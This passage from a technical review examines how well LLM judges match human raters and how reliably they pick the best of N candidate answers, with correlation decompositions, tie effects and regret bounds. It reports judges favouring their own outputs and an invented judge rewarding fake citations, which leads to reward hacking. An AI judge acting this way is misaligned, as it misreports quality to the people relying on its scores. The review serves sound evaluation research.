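A random ranking would get three pairs right on average. Some of the errors may be harmless, because the physicians rated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost equally for accuracy, and swapping those two lowers tau by a third. But a near-tie doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 judged its own answers favourably, since the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria.

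It is often much easier to rank systems correctly than to judge individual replies. Huang, Zhu and colleagues ranked 29 chatbot configurations by how often they broke the rules, and the rankings from any two of their three judges had a correlation of at least 0.96. Yet pairs of judges gave different verdicts on 14% to 26% of individual replies. The rankings still agreed because the chatbots differed widely, with violation rates from about 14% to 68%, and errors on single replies mostly averaged out. Errors can't average out this way when a judge picks one answer for one prompt.

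In the drug-discovery study, the best judge differed from the experts' majority on 16 of 120 scores, and never by more than one step on a three-step scale. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because the majority never gave a failing score for relevance or clarity of structure. A judge that was always generous would have matched it on most of those items. The experts agreed well with each other only on completeness. For the other three criteria, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.12 and 0.27. One expert thought that one of the 30 answers fell short of the assistant's proper scope, while another thought 13 did.

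### Judges that agree with each other

The evidence for relying on agreement among several LLM judges when human labels are scarce is weak. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares LLMs with experts in judging replies to hateful posts. When comparing pairs of replies, the open model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.107 with the experts, barely above chance, and 0.390 with other LLMs. In 109 of 132 comparisons, it was closer to another LLM than to the experts.

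Larger models agreed with it more. For coherence, its average kappa was 0.44 with small models and 0.72 with large ones, peaking at 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B, but its kappa with the experts in the same setting was 0.214. Anyone who saw only the LLMs' verdicts would have concluded that the judgement was reliable and that large models were converging on the right answer.

The flattery results follow the same pattern. On the full set of replies, kappa between any two of the three judges was at least 0.68 for flattery, among the highest of the nine rules. On the smaller sample, kappa between each judge and people was between 0.33 and 0.44, compared with 0.76 between two people. The judges therefore seem to share an idea of flattery that differs from the human one, so their low agreement with people does not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

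*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that across languages, too, LLM scores are closer to one another than to human scores. In the most favourable case, judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.418 with people's, compared with 0.474 between people. Correlations were much lower in other cases. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 0.123, below the 0.184 of a calibrated judge with 24 billion parameters. Ten of the judges, including every model built for Indian languages, were no closer to the human ratings than chance would predict.

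In that study, agreement with people varied more between languages than between judges. A developer who has validated a judge in English and wants to use it in another language would therefore learn more from collecting human ratings in that language than from trying a different model.

Panels of LLM judges helped with German law exams but hurt with clinical answers, where the panel did worse than either Gemini or Claude alone. Pooling judgments cancels errors that the judges make independently, but not errors they share.

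### Systematic causes of disagreement

Random noise explains little of the gap. Granqvist and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same answers, and Fleiss's kappa between the runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. Running a judge again will therefore mostly return the same verdict, even when it is wrong. The human experts were less consistent. On five questions that appeared twice, the average weighted kappa between each expert's two sets of scores was 0.69.

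**Answer order.** An average can hide a judge's preference for one position. A judge with 80% agreement overall might agree with people 90% of the time when their favourite comes first and 70% when it comes second. Han and colleagues guard against order effects even when scoring single answers, by swapping the answer with the reference and averaging the two scores. Human verdicts can also depend on order, so they are an imperfect standard for measuring this bias.

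A judge's preference for longer answers counts as an error only if people don't share it, and the physicians in the clinical study partly did. On accuracy and completeness, each of the four systems won more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one, though length had little effect on ratings of the sources. A judge that ignored length entirely might therefore agree with these physicians less. A preference for longer answers also can't explain why GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, since they were the shorter ones in 83% of comparisons.

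**Style and literal reading.** Gemini 3.1 Pro and the chemists disagreed on clarity of structure in four cases, and Gemini gave the higher rating in all four. One answer was only a software error message and failed every other criterion, but the judge rated it clear because it was neatly laid out. This was a fair reading of its instructions, which were to ignore content when assessing structure.

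The judge and the experts disagreed on completeness in seven cases, and the judge was stricter in all of them. In four, it gave less than full marks because a table lacked a column mentioned in the instructions. In two of those four, an expert had noticed the same omission and still called the answer complete, presumably because a chemist could use it as it was. Adding expert-scored examples to the judge's prompt reduced the disagreements from seven to five.

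**Exaggeration.** LLM judges tend to score systems further apart than people do. Feng, Patel and colleagues found this with clinical answers, and *EuroExec* (2026) found it with executive business decisions. The judge in *EuroExec*, DeepSeek V4 Pro, correlated better with human evaluators than the evaluators did with each other. But it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and the paper treats the high correlation as an artefact of this wider spread in scores.

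Stretching all the scores by the same factor would not change a correlation, so the likelier explanation is that the judge separates strong models from weak ones very consistently but misses finer differences. That would produce a high correlation over answers from many models but help little in choosing among several answers from one model. Neither exaggeration nor uniform harshness by itself affects best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

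A judge may show self-preference, favouring its own answers or those of related models. This is hard to measure because those answers may be better. Huang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared judges from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer violations than GPT-5.4 in every chatbot's replies, but the difference was 5.6 percentage points larger for Anthropic's models than for the rest. Part of that gap was unrelated to the company, since Claude was also more lenient towards other chatbots with few violations. After accounting for this, about four points remained for the Claude Opus models.

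Four points is small compared with GPT-5.5's error in the clinical study, where a judge preferred answers that specialists rated worst. The difference may come from the task, because applying a rule about claiming to have a body depends less on taste than making a general comparison of two medical answers. Self-preference should also matter less when all the candidates come from the same model, as in basic best-of-N selection, than when a judge compares answers from several models or from a model and a person.

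**Missing expertise.** A judge that ranks clinical answers differently from physicians might lack medical knowledge, or it might have that knowledge but prioritize different qualities in an answer. The agreement figures look the same in both cases. The best evidence that knowledge matters comes from DeCE, where correlation with legal experts more than doubled when the judge used criteria drawn from a correct answer. Part of that improvement could come simply from having explicit criteria.

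### What stronger models have changed

The cleanest comparison between generations comes from *Judge's Verdict*, in which every model judged the same answers. Among Meta's Llama models, agreement rises steeply with size and then stops rising:

| Model | Kappa with annotators |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.790 |

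The levelling off is unsurprising, because people's agreement with each other is also about 0.80. OpenAI's scores are more puzzling, because they rose from 0.723 for GPT-4 to 0.792 for GPT-4.1 and 0.806 for GPT-4.5, then fell to 0.720 for the newer GPT-5-chat, which also failed the second step of the test. GPT-5-chat may have interpreted the references more strictly than the annotators did, as Gemini did with the chemists' instructions, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

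GPT-5 also agreed least with the experts on drug discovery, on every criterion, while Llama 3.1 70B, a much older open model, scored well enough that Granqvist and colleagues consider it an excellent choice of judge. So a newer model doesn't guarantee closer agreement, and for tasks with a reference or a clear rubric, models that are now old have largely closed the gap.

On tasks that rely on taste or professional judgement, models from 2026 still fall well short of matching people's preferences. The judges that missed flattery and ranked the clinical systems in the wrong order include Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since and may have narrowed some of these gaps.

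Self-preference does not appear to shrink as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. This bias could be harmful in professional work, where even the best models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

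A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met about two thirds of the requirements in the previous round of these tests. A judge that favoured its own report could therefore pass over a better one written by a person.

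## Why good overall agreement does not show that a judge can pick the best answer

A correlation that pools answers to many prompts can be high because the judge gives low scores on prompts where all the answers are poor and high scores on prompts where all of them are good. Telling these prompts apart helps when comparing whole systems, but not when choosing among four drafts of the same email.

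### Prompt averages and deviations

Landesberg separates the two abilities by splitting every score into two parts. For candidate i of prompt x, with S for the judge's score and O for the reference score that it should match,

S(x, i) = μ_S(x) + ε_S(x, i)

O(x, i) = μ_O(x) + ε_O(x, i)

Here μ is the average score of all the candidates for a prompt, and ε is one candidate's deviation from that average. Raising μ_S by ten points raises the score of every candidate for that prompt equally, so the judge's pick depends only on the deviations.

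Suppose a tenant needs four different emails and a chatbot writes two drafts of each. The scores are invented.

| Email | Tenant's scores | Judge's scores | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank a neighbour | 0.9 and 0.8 | 9 and 8 | The better draft |
| Request a parking permit | 0.7 and 0.6 | 6 and 7 | The worse draft |
| Report broken heating | 0.5 and 0.4 | 5 and 4 | The better draft |
| Dispute a deposit | 0.3 and 0.2 | 2 and 3 | The worse draft |

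Over all eight drafts, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95. Yet the tenant's scores for the picked drafts average 0.55, the same as expected from a coin toss, while always picking the better draft would give 0.60. The correlation is zero once each email's average is subtracted from its drafts' scores.

That last figure is the within-prompt correlation. The loss in quality shows up in the recovery:

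recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% here, and it would be 100% for a judge that always picked the better draft.

The overall correlation combines agreement on the prompt averages with agreement on the deviations:

r_overall = r_between × √(b_S × b_O) + r_within × √(w_S × w_O)

For each set of scores, the b term is the share of the variance between prompts, and the w term is the share within prompts. If most of the variance is between prompts, the second term is small no matter how well the judge ranks the candidates. Landesberg sketches a proof that an overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

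### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main test uses prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt has four answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
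| Overall correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to which the judge gave the same score | 67% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Picks that were the best of the four | 31.6% |

A random choice would find the best answer 25% of the time, so the judge gained less than seven points on that measure.

About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. With these shares in the formula, the deviations account for only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge could not tell the four answers apart, and would rise only to 0.63 if its deviations matched the reference perfectly.

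Similar scores can still be good enough to compare systems. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a cheap judge to compare the average quality of five systems on nearly the same set of prompts. The judge's raw scores put 91% of pairs in the right order, though one system was deliberately bad, which made four of the ten pairs easy.

Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't solve the selection problem either, because the judge's choice of answer depends only on the order of the scores. When Landesberg applied an order-preserving adjustment to five judges' scores, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A team could report a clear improvement in agreement while its users saw almost the same answers.

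The five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Within-prompt correlation was lower than overall correlation for every judge. Ranking the judges by overall correlation still gave the right order of recovery here, so overall correlation can be informative when several judges score the same answers. It is much less informative about how well any one judge picks the best answer.

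### Where the reference scores come from

None of these figures directly measures agreement with people. Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier project and doesn't rebuild them from human votes. They appear to be the GPT-5 scores that Landesberg and Narayan describe, which cover the same prompts and the same five kinds of answer. If so, the test measures how well a judge reproduces GPT-5's choices, and GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

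The identity of the main judge is also uncertain. Landesberg names it as GPT-5 at temperature 0, a setting that minimises randomness. But Landesberg and Narayan report that GPT-5 did not offer this setting when they ran their experiments, and that they used the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as their temperature-0 judge. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8%, nearly four times the main judge's figure. This may be because the main judge's scores came from GPT-4.1 nano.

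The decomposition is arithmetic, so it holds for scores from any model or from people. These data can't establish how much of the variance in human scores lies between prompts, or that GPT-5 recovers only 21% of the possible gain.

### How ties turn selection into a lottery

The main judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, and the choice between them was random. When two answers differed by ten points on the reference scale, the judge's scores differed by less than two points on average, which is too small to show up in scores that move in steps of about five.

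An agreement rate that leaves out ties can hide this. When the main judge gave two answers different scores, it had the order right 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on the pairs they separated, at 76.5% and 77.7%, but GPT-5.2 separated three quarters of the pairs and Claude only two fifths. Claude's more frequent ties probably explain much of the 22-point difference in their recovery.

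A finer scale would not necessarily help. In a simulation that held the judge's underlying noise fixed, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. So 20 levels can be enough if the judge spreads the answers to one prompt across them, but the main judge used its levels mostly to distinguish one prompt from another.

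Breaking ties with more scores also had a modest effect. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

Ties also make it less useful to consult a better judge whenever the top two scores are close. Landesberg simulated this, consulting the reference on a quarter of prompts. Choosing those prompts by the gap between the top two scores gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for choosing them at random and 0.834 for choosing them perfectly. Asking the judge for a range of plausible scores worked better in a smaller test, where choosing prompts by the width of that range captured 26% of the achievable gain, compared with 5% for choosing them by the gap.

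### Easy comparisons inflate the results

Agreement on pairs avoids the problem with prompt averages, because both answers respond to the same prompt. But it has a similar weakness when some pairs are easy. The dataset includes a fifth answer to each prompt, which the model wrote to be unhelpful on purpose. Adding it changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Four similar answers | With the bad answer added |
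|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge was no better at separating the original four answers. The average rose because the judge agreed with the reference on 98.2% of the untied pairs that included the bad answer. Even recovery more than tripled, because a random choice now picks the bad answer a fifth of the time and the judge gets credit for avoiding it. Recovery figures are therefore comparable only between similar sets of candidates.

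In ordinary best-of-N selection, one model generates all the candidates with the same instructions, so they may be harder to tell apart than Landesberg's four. A pilot tested this with four fresh answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the true recovery could be much higher, but the pilot is a reason to test judges on the kind of candidates they will have to choose between.

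### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

If ties hide differences that a judge can detect, asking it to compare two answers directly should reveal some of them. On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparisons. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one answer. On these pairs, the judge nearly always picked a winner when comparing directly, with 78.5% accuracy. Across the dataset, accuracy ranged from about 66% when the two answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart. The sample included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures.

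The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates. There the judge held a round robin over all six pairs for each prompt:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. The samples are too small to show that comparing is worse, but they give no sign of the large gain seen with two candidates.

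Part of the increase from 21.1% to 61.2% may come from using a stronger model, because it is unclear which model was the main judge. The stored scores may have come from GPT-4.1 nano and the 7,000 comparisons from GPT-5. The four-candidate test is small, but it is a cleaner comparison of the two formats because it ran both afresh with the same model.

### How much within-prompt correlation is enough?

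A simple model gives a first answer. Suppose that the candidates for a prompt are independent, that there are no ties, and that the judge's and the human's deviations are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations. The human score of any candidate is then

O = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × W

where W is random noise unrelated to the judge's scores. The judge picks the candidate with the highest S. Because W is unrelated to S, it averages zero for the picked candidate as it does for any other. So the expected human score of the pick is

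E[O of the pick] = ρ × E[highest S] = ρ × m_N

where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N independent standard normal draws. Perfect selection would give m_N and random selection would give 0, so

recovery = ρ × m_N / m_N = ρ

In this model, recovering half the possible gain takes a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, whether there are four candidates or a hundred.

The chance of picking the single best candidate behaves differently. With two candidates it is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and it falls as N grows. For ρ = 0.27, the model gives:

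| Candidates | Best candidate, in standard deviations above average | Judge's pick | Recovery | Chance that the pick is the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 27% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 27% | 19% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 27% | 4% |

With 100 candidates, the judge almost never picks the best one, but its pick is better on average than its pick from four. The regret, meaning the gap in quality between the judge's pick and the best candidate, also grows from 0.75 standard deviations with four candidates to 1.83 with 100. Adding candidates therefore makes it harder to guarantee that the judge will pick the best answer, even though users get better answers.

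These figures are averages that rest on a convenient assumption about the judge's errors. A judge that badly overrates a few poor answers could do much worse when there are many candidates, and worst-case bounds have to allow for that. A weak judge might also do better than these averages if its errors cancel out over repeated comparisons.

The model fits Landesberg's data fairly well. For the main judge, it predicts a recovery of 27% and a 35% chance of picking the best answer, and the observed figures were 21.0% and 31.6%. For all five judges on the smaller sample, recovery was within about six percentage points of the prediction. The model fits other datasets less consistently. On 512 mathematics problems with a within-prompt correlation of 0.30, recovery was about 30%, as predicted, but on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 with a correlation of 0.63, recovery was 87%, which is higher than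 predicted.

Landesberg also gives thresholds for best-of-four selection, which are more lenient than the normal model at the lower end:

| Target recovery | Correlation required by Landesberg's thresholds | Correlation required by the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The main judge recovered less than these thresholds imply. Its correlation of 0.27 is above the 0.17 listed for 25% recovery, but it recovered only 21.0%. Interpolating between the first two thresholds gives an expected recovery of about 35%. Three of the five judges on the smaller sample (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Llama) also fell short of the recovery the thresholds imply, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

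Landesberg does not explain this gap or how the thresholds were calculated, but gives reasons for the smaller gap between 21.0% and the normal model's 27% that probably apply here too. The main one is ties, which leave most choices to chance. The judge's noise may also vary with the quality of the answer, and the scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Until someone tests the thresholds on other data, it seems safer to expect recovery no higher than the within-prompt correlation, and lower if the judge often ties.

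Landesberg advises that best-of-four selection starts to be worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini were just above that level, and each recovered a little under half the possible gain.

### Finding one sound report among several flawed ones

The falling chance of picking the best candidate also appears in work on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took agents' reports and the records of how the agents produced them, and used a language model to insert one error into a copy of each. Two annotators checked the results. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed copy.

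Among 14 judges, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest success rates on the reports (47.5%) and on tool-use errors (54.5%), while GPT-OSS-120B had the highest on reasoning errors (45.7%). Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean a judge did worse than guessing. The task was difficult partly because one small error had little effect on the score of a long document. When GPT-5.4 scored only the altered reasoning step, with the earlier steps for context, its success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7%.

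In a harder test, the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies at once. Success rates fell, most of all for the records of the agents' work. The judges scored each candidate separately, so a larger set gave the original more chances to lose or tie, as in the normal model, without making the judges less accurate.

The test also gives a judge no credit for picking an answer that is almost as good as the best one. One of the planted errors changes "admits" to "admit", which would make almost no difference to a reader. *Time to REFLECT* therefore tests whether judges notice specific faults, but it can't show how much quality people would lose from the judges' picks.

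### When more accurate judgements don't give better results

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the more accurate of two judging methods was often less useful for training. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The researchers measured accuracy against the verdicts of three stronger models, then used the judges' scores to train small models with a method that samples eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

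With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. When results from a weaker judge are included, the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ratings' finer distinctions, which reduced ties between answers to the same question in all eight settings they examined. If all eight answers to a question get the same score, they provide no training signal under this method, however accurate the score is.

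This evidence is only suggestive. Many differences between the trained models were about one percentage point, and the accuracy measure gave ratings partial credit for near misses, so it did not test the two formats in quite the same way. Accuracy and usefulness also fell together in another experiment, where the judge checked all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. Accuracy dropped in seven of eight settings, ties became more common in seven of eight, and the trained models did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons.

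Zhang and colleagues also tested selection directly, with sets of 4 to 40 answers from an unchanged model. The judges' picks beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40, a factor of 2.2. The normal model predicts a factor of 2.1, so the judges' recovery seems to have stayed roughly the same as the sets grew.

Unlike most judges, however, these judges saw the list of criteria that the final grader, another language model, would use to score the picked answer. There is no such list for a tenant's preferences, so a judge choosing among 40 emails might gain much less.

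## How small the judge's error must be as the number of candidates grows

The easiest guarantee to prove requires the strongest assumption, that the judge's score for every candidate is within ε of the human score. The picked answer is then at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, regardless of the number of candidates.

### When every score is close to the human one

Let J be the judge's score and H the human score, on the same scale. The pick is the candidate with the highest J, and the best candidate is the one with the highest H. Then

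H(best) − H(pick) ≤ [J(best) + ε] − [J(pick) − ε]

= [J(best) − J(pick)] + 2ε ≤ 2ε

The first line applies the assumption to both answers, and the last step holds because no candidate has a higher J than the pick.

No bound smaller than 2ε follows from this assumption. If a tenant scores two drafts at 0.70 and 0.50 and ε is 0.10, the judge may score both at 0.60. If the tie-break then picks the second draft, the tenant loses 0.20, which is exactly 2ε.

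*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same inequality for a program that chooses how to allocate a computing budget. It also proves a sharper version, in which the loss is at most the largest signed error minus the smallest, so a judge that scores every draft 0.3 too low causes no loss. If we divide the judge's scores for the four heating emails by ten, the errors are −0.20, +0.10, +0.10 and 0. The basic inequality then limits the loss to 0.40 and the sharper one limits it to 0.30, while the tenant's actual loss was 0.10.

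Nobody can check the assumption, because it covers every answer the model might write. If a team labels 300 answers and finds no error larger than ε, it can conclude with 95% confidence that such errors affect at most about 1% of answers. But if the true rate is 1%, a set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one answer with such an error, and the judge will pick that answer if it overrates it enough.

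### When only the average error is small

A few hundred labels can give a good estimate of the judge's average error on typical answers, but best-of-N selection doesn't return typical answers. If the model writes a certain kind of draft with probability q, the chance that at least one of N drafts is of that kind is at most N × q. Selection can therefore make a rare kind of draft up to N times as likely to be returned, and the increase is close to N times when the judge ranks that kind above everything else.

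In an invented example, the tenant's scores for 99% of drafts are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the judge gives these drafts the same scores. The other 1% cite a law that doesn't exist. The tenant scores them at about 0, but the judge ranks them above all the other drafts.

| Drafts | Chance of picking a fake citation | Tenant's average score for the pick | Win rate against a random draft |
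|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.65 | 66% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.69 | 77% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.70 | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.66 | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.42 | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.29 | 37% |

This judge agrees with the tenant on 98% of pairs, yet when it chooses from 100 drafts, its picks are much worse than a draft chosen at random. The average score of its picks peaks at six drafts and falls as more are added. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation or reward hacking.

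The two-line proof still works with an average error, but the bound on the loss then grows with the number of candidates. Let r be the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error on typical answers. The largest squared error among N candidates can't exceed the sum of all N squared errors, so the largest error is at most √N × r on average. The expected loss against the best candidate is therefore at most 2√N × r. To guarantee an expected loss of no more than 0.10 this way, r must be at most 0.025 with four candidates, 0.0125 with 16 and 0.005 with 100.

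The possible benefit of more candidates grows much more slowly than √N. For normally distributed scores, the best of N candidates is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that limit by about 1.7 and √N by 10.

### A guarantee on the expected score

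Huang and colleagues compare the picked answer with the answers of a fixed, better model, and measure the generator's coverage with a coefficient C. For an answer y, let π*(y) be the probability that the better model writes it and π(y) the probability that the generator does. C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers from the better model.

A larger C means worse generator coverage. If the two models are identical, C is 1. If the better model writes only emails like those in the top 5% of the generator's output, in the same proportions, C is 20.

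With human scores between 0 and 1, the bound for best-of-N is

regret ≲ C × log(1/r) / N + √N × r

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound applies once N is larger than a constant times C × log(1/r). The first term shrinks as N grows, because more drafts make it likelier that one of them is as good as the better model's answer. The second term grows with N, because a larger set gives the judge's rare errors more chances to decide the pick.

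The two terms balance when N is roughly (C/r)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which gives a regret of around (C × r²)^(1/3). To choose this N, a team would have to know C and r for the prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins.

Some regret is unavoidable. For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a combination of judge, human scores and better model for which

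regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × r²)

With C = 100 and r = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing power doesn't help, because the judge's scores lack the necessary information. A particular judge with the same r may do far better, but no one can guarantee that from C and r alone.

Best-of-N doesn't always get regret down to that level. Huang and colleagues construct cases, with C close to a constant, in which its regret is of order r^(2/3) for any N, while the unavoidable part is of order r. For r = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N falls short because N is its only setting, and raising N to find better drafts also increases the exposure to the judge's errors.

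However, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal if every answer's probability under the better model is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the generator. Right-or-wrong answers satisfy this condition when the generator has a reasonable chance of being right.

### Choosing less greedily

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that separates the two jobs. It has a caution setting β as well as N:

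1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, J − λ)/β over the answers equals 1.
3. Go through a set of answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and return the first one accepted.

The four heating emails, A to D, have judge scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Setting β to 0.1 gives λ = 0.6, so the algorithm returns B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. With β = 0.05 it always returns B, as best-of-N does. With β = 0.2 it also returns C 17% of the time.

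The caution limits the damage from rare errors because the algorithm can't raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of about 1/β, however many answers it draws. In the best-of-N bound, the corresponding factor is N, which can grow without limit. With β = r/√C, the regret is of order √(C × r²), which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant, and the guarantee does not weaken as N increases. But the best β, like the best N, depends on C and r, so β must be tuned instead of N. Huang and colleagues argue that β is easier to tune because the harm from a poor choice doesn't grow with more computing.

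Their experiments give the algorithm modest support. They used the small model Phi-3-Mini to answer mathematics and chemistry questions, with four reward models as judges and 2¹³ (8,192) candidates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the cautious algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the cautious algorithm did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The cautious algorithm had the higher average in eight of 12 comparisons, but these results used the best β for each comparison, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The theory predicts little difference on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and all of these tasks were of that kind.

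### A guarantee on the win rate

Sriraman and Block start from the judge's pairwise error, δ. Like best-of-N, δ depends only on the order of the judge's scores. In the example with the fake citations, δ is about 2%.

Their upper bound has the same shape as the one for expected scores. Up to a constant, the loss in win rate compared with a better model is at most

N × δ × log(1/δ) + (the part of the better model's output that the generator can't reproduce in about N/log(1/δ) tries)

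Suppose the better model writes only emails from the top 5% of the generator's. With M tries, a fraction 1 − M/20 of the better model's output is out of the generator's reach, and this fraction falls to zero at 20 tries and stays there. Drawing more candidates shrinks this part of the shortfall but increases the part due to the judge's error.

One step of the proof gives a guarantee with no hidden constants. If there are no ties, the judge's pick from N answers beats one fresh answer from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), as measured by the judge's scores. This is because all N + 1 answers are equally likely to have the highest score, and the pick loses only if the fresh answer has it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a study of selection with private preference data, gives the same figure and warns that regret can be large even when this win rate is high.

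The human win rate may be lower, because the judge and the human order some pairs differently. For a typical answer compared with another typical answer, this happens with probability δ. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times likelier than before, so for the pick it happens with probability at most N × δ. Therefore

human win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N × δ

The pick is certain to beat a random draft more than half the time if δ is below (N − 1)/(2N(N + 1)). The table gives the largest pairwise error at which the formula guarantees each win rate.

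| Candidates | Win rate by the judge's own scores | More than 50% guaranteed | 60% guaranteed | 75% guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 8.3% | 3.3% | Impossible |
| 4 | 80.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

For large N, the permitted error for a better-than-random pick is close to 1/(2N), so doubling the number of candidates roughly halves it. For a given error δ, the guarantee is strongest at about 1/√δ − 1 candidates, where it equals (1 − √δ)². This gives a guarantee of 64% with four candidates when the error is 4%, and 81% with nine when the error is 1%. A 90% guarantee requires an error of at most about 0.26%.

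These results are weaker when the judge gives tied scores. A judge that gives every answer the same score has a win rate of 50% by its own scores, whatever N is. The table is therefore too generous for judges like the main one in Landesberg's data, which nearly always tied two or more answers for the top score.

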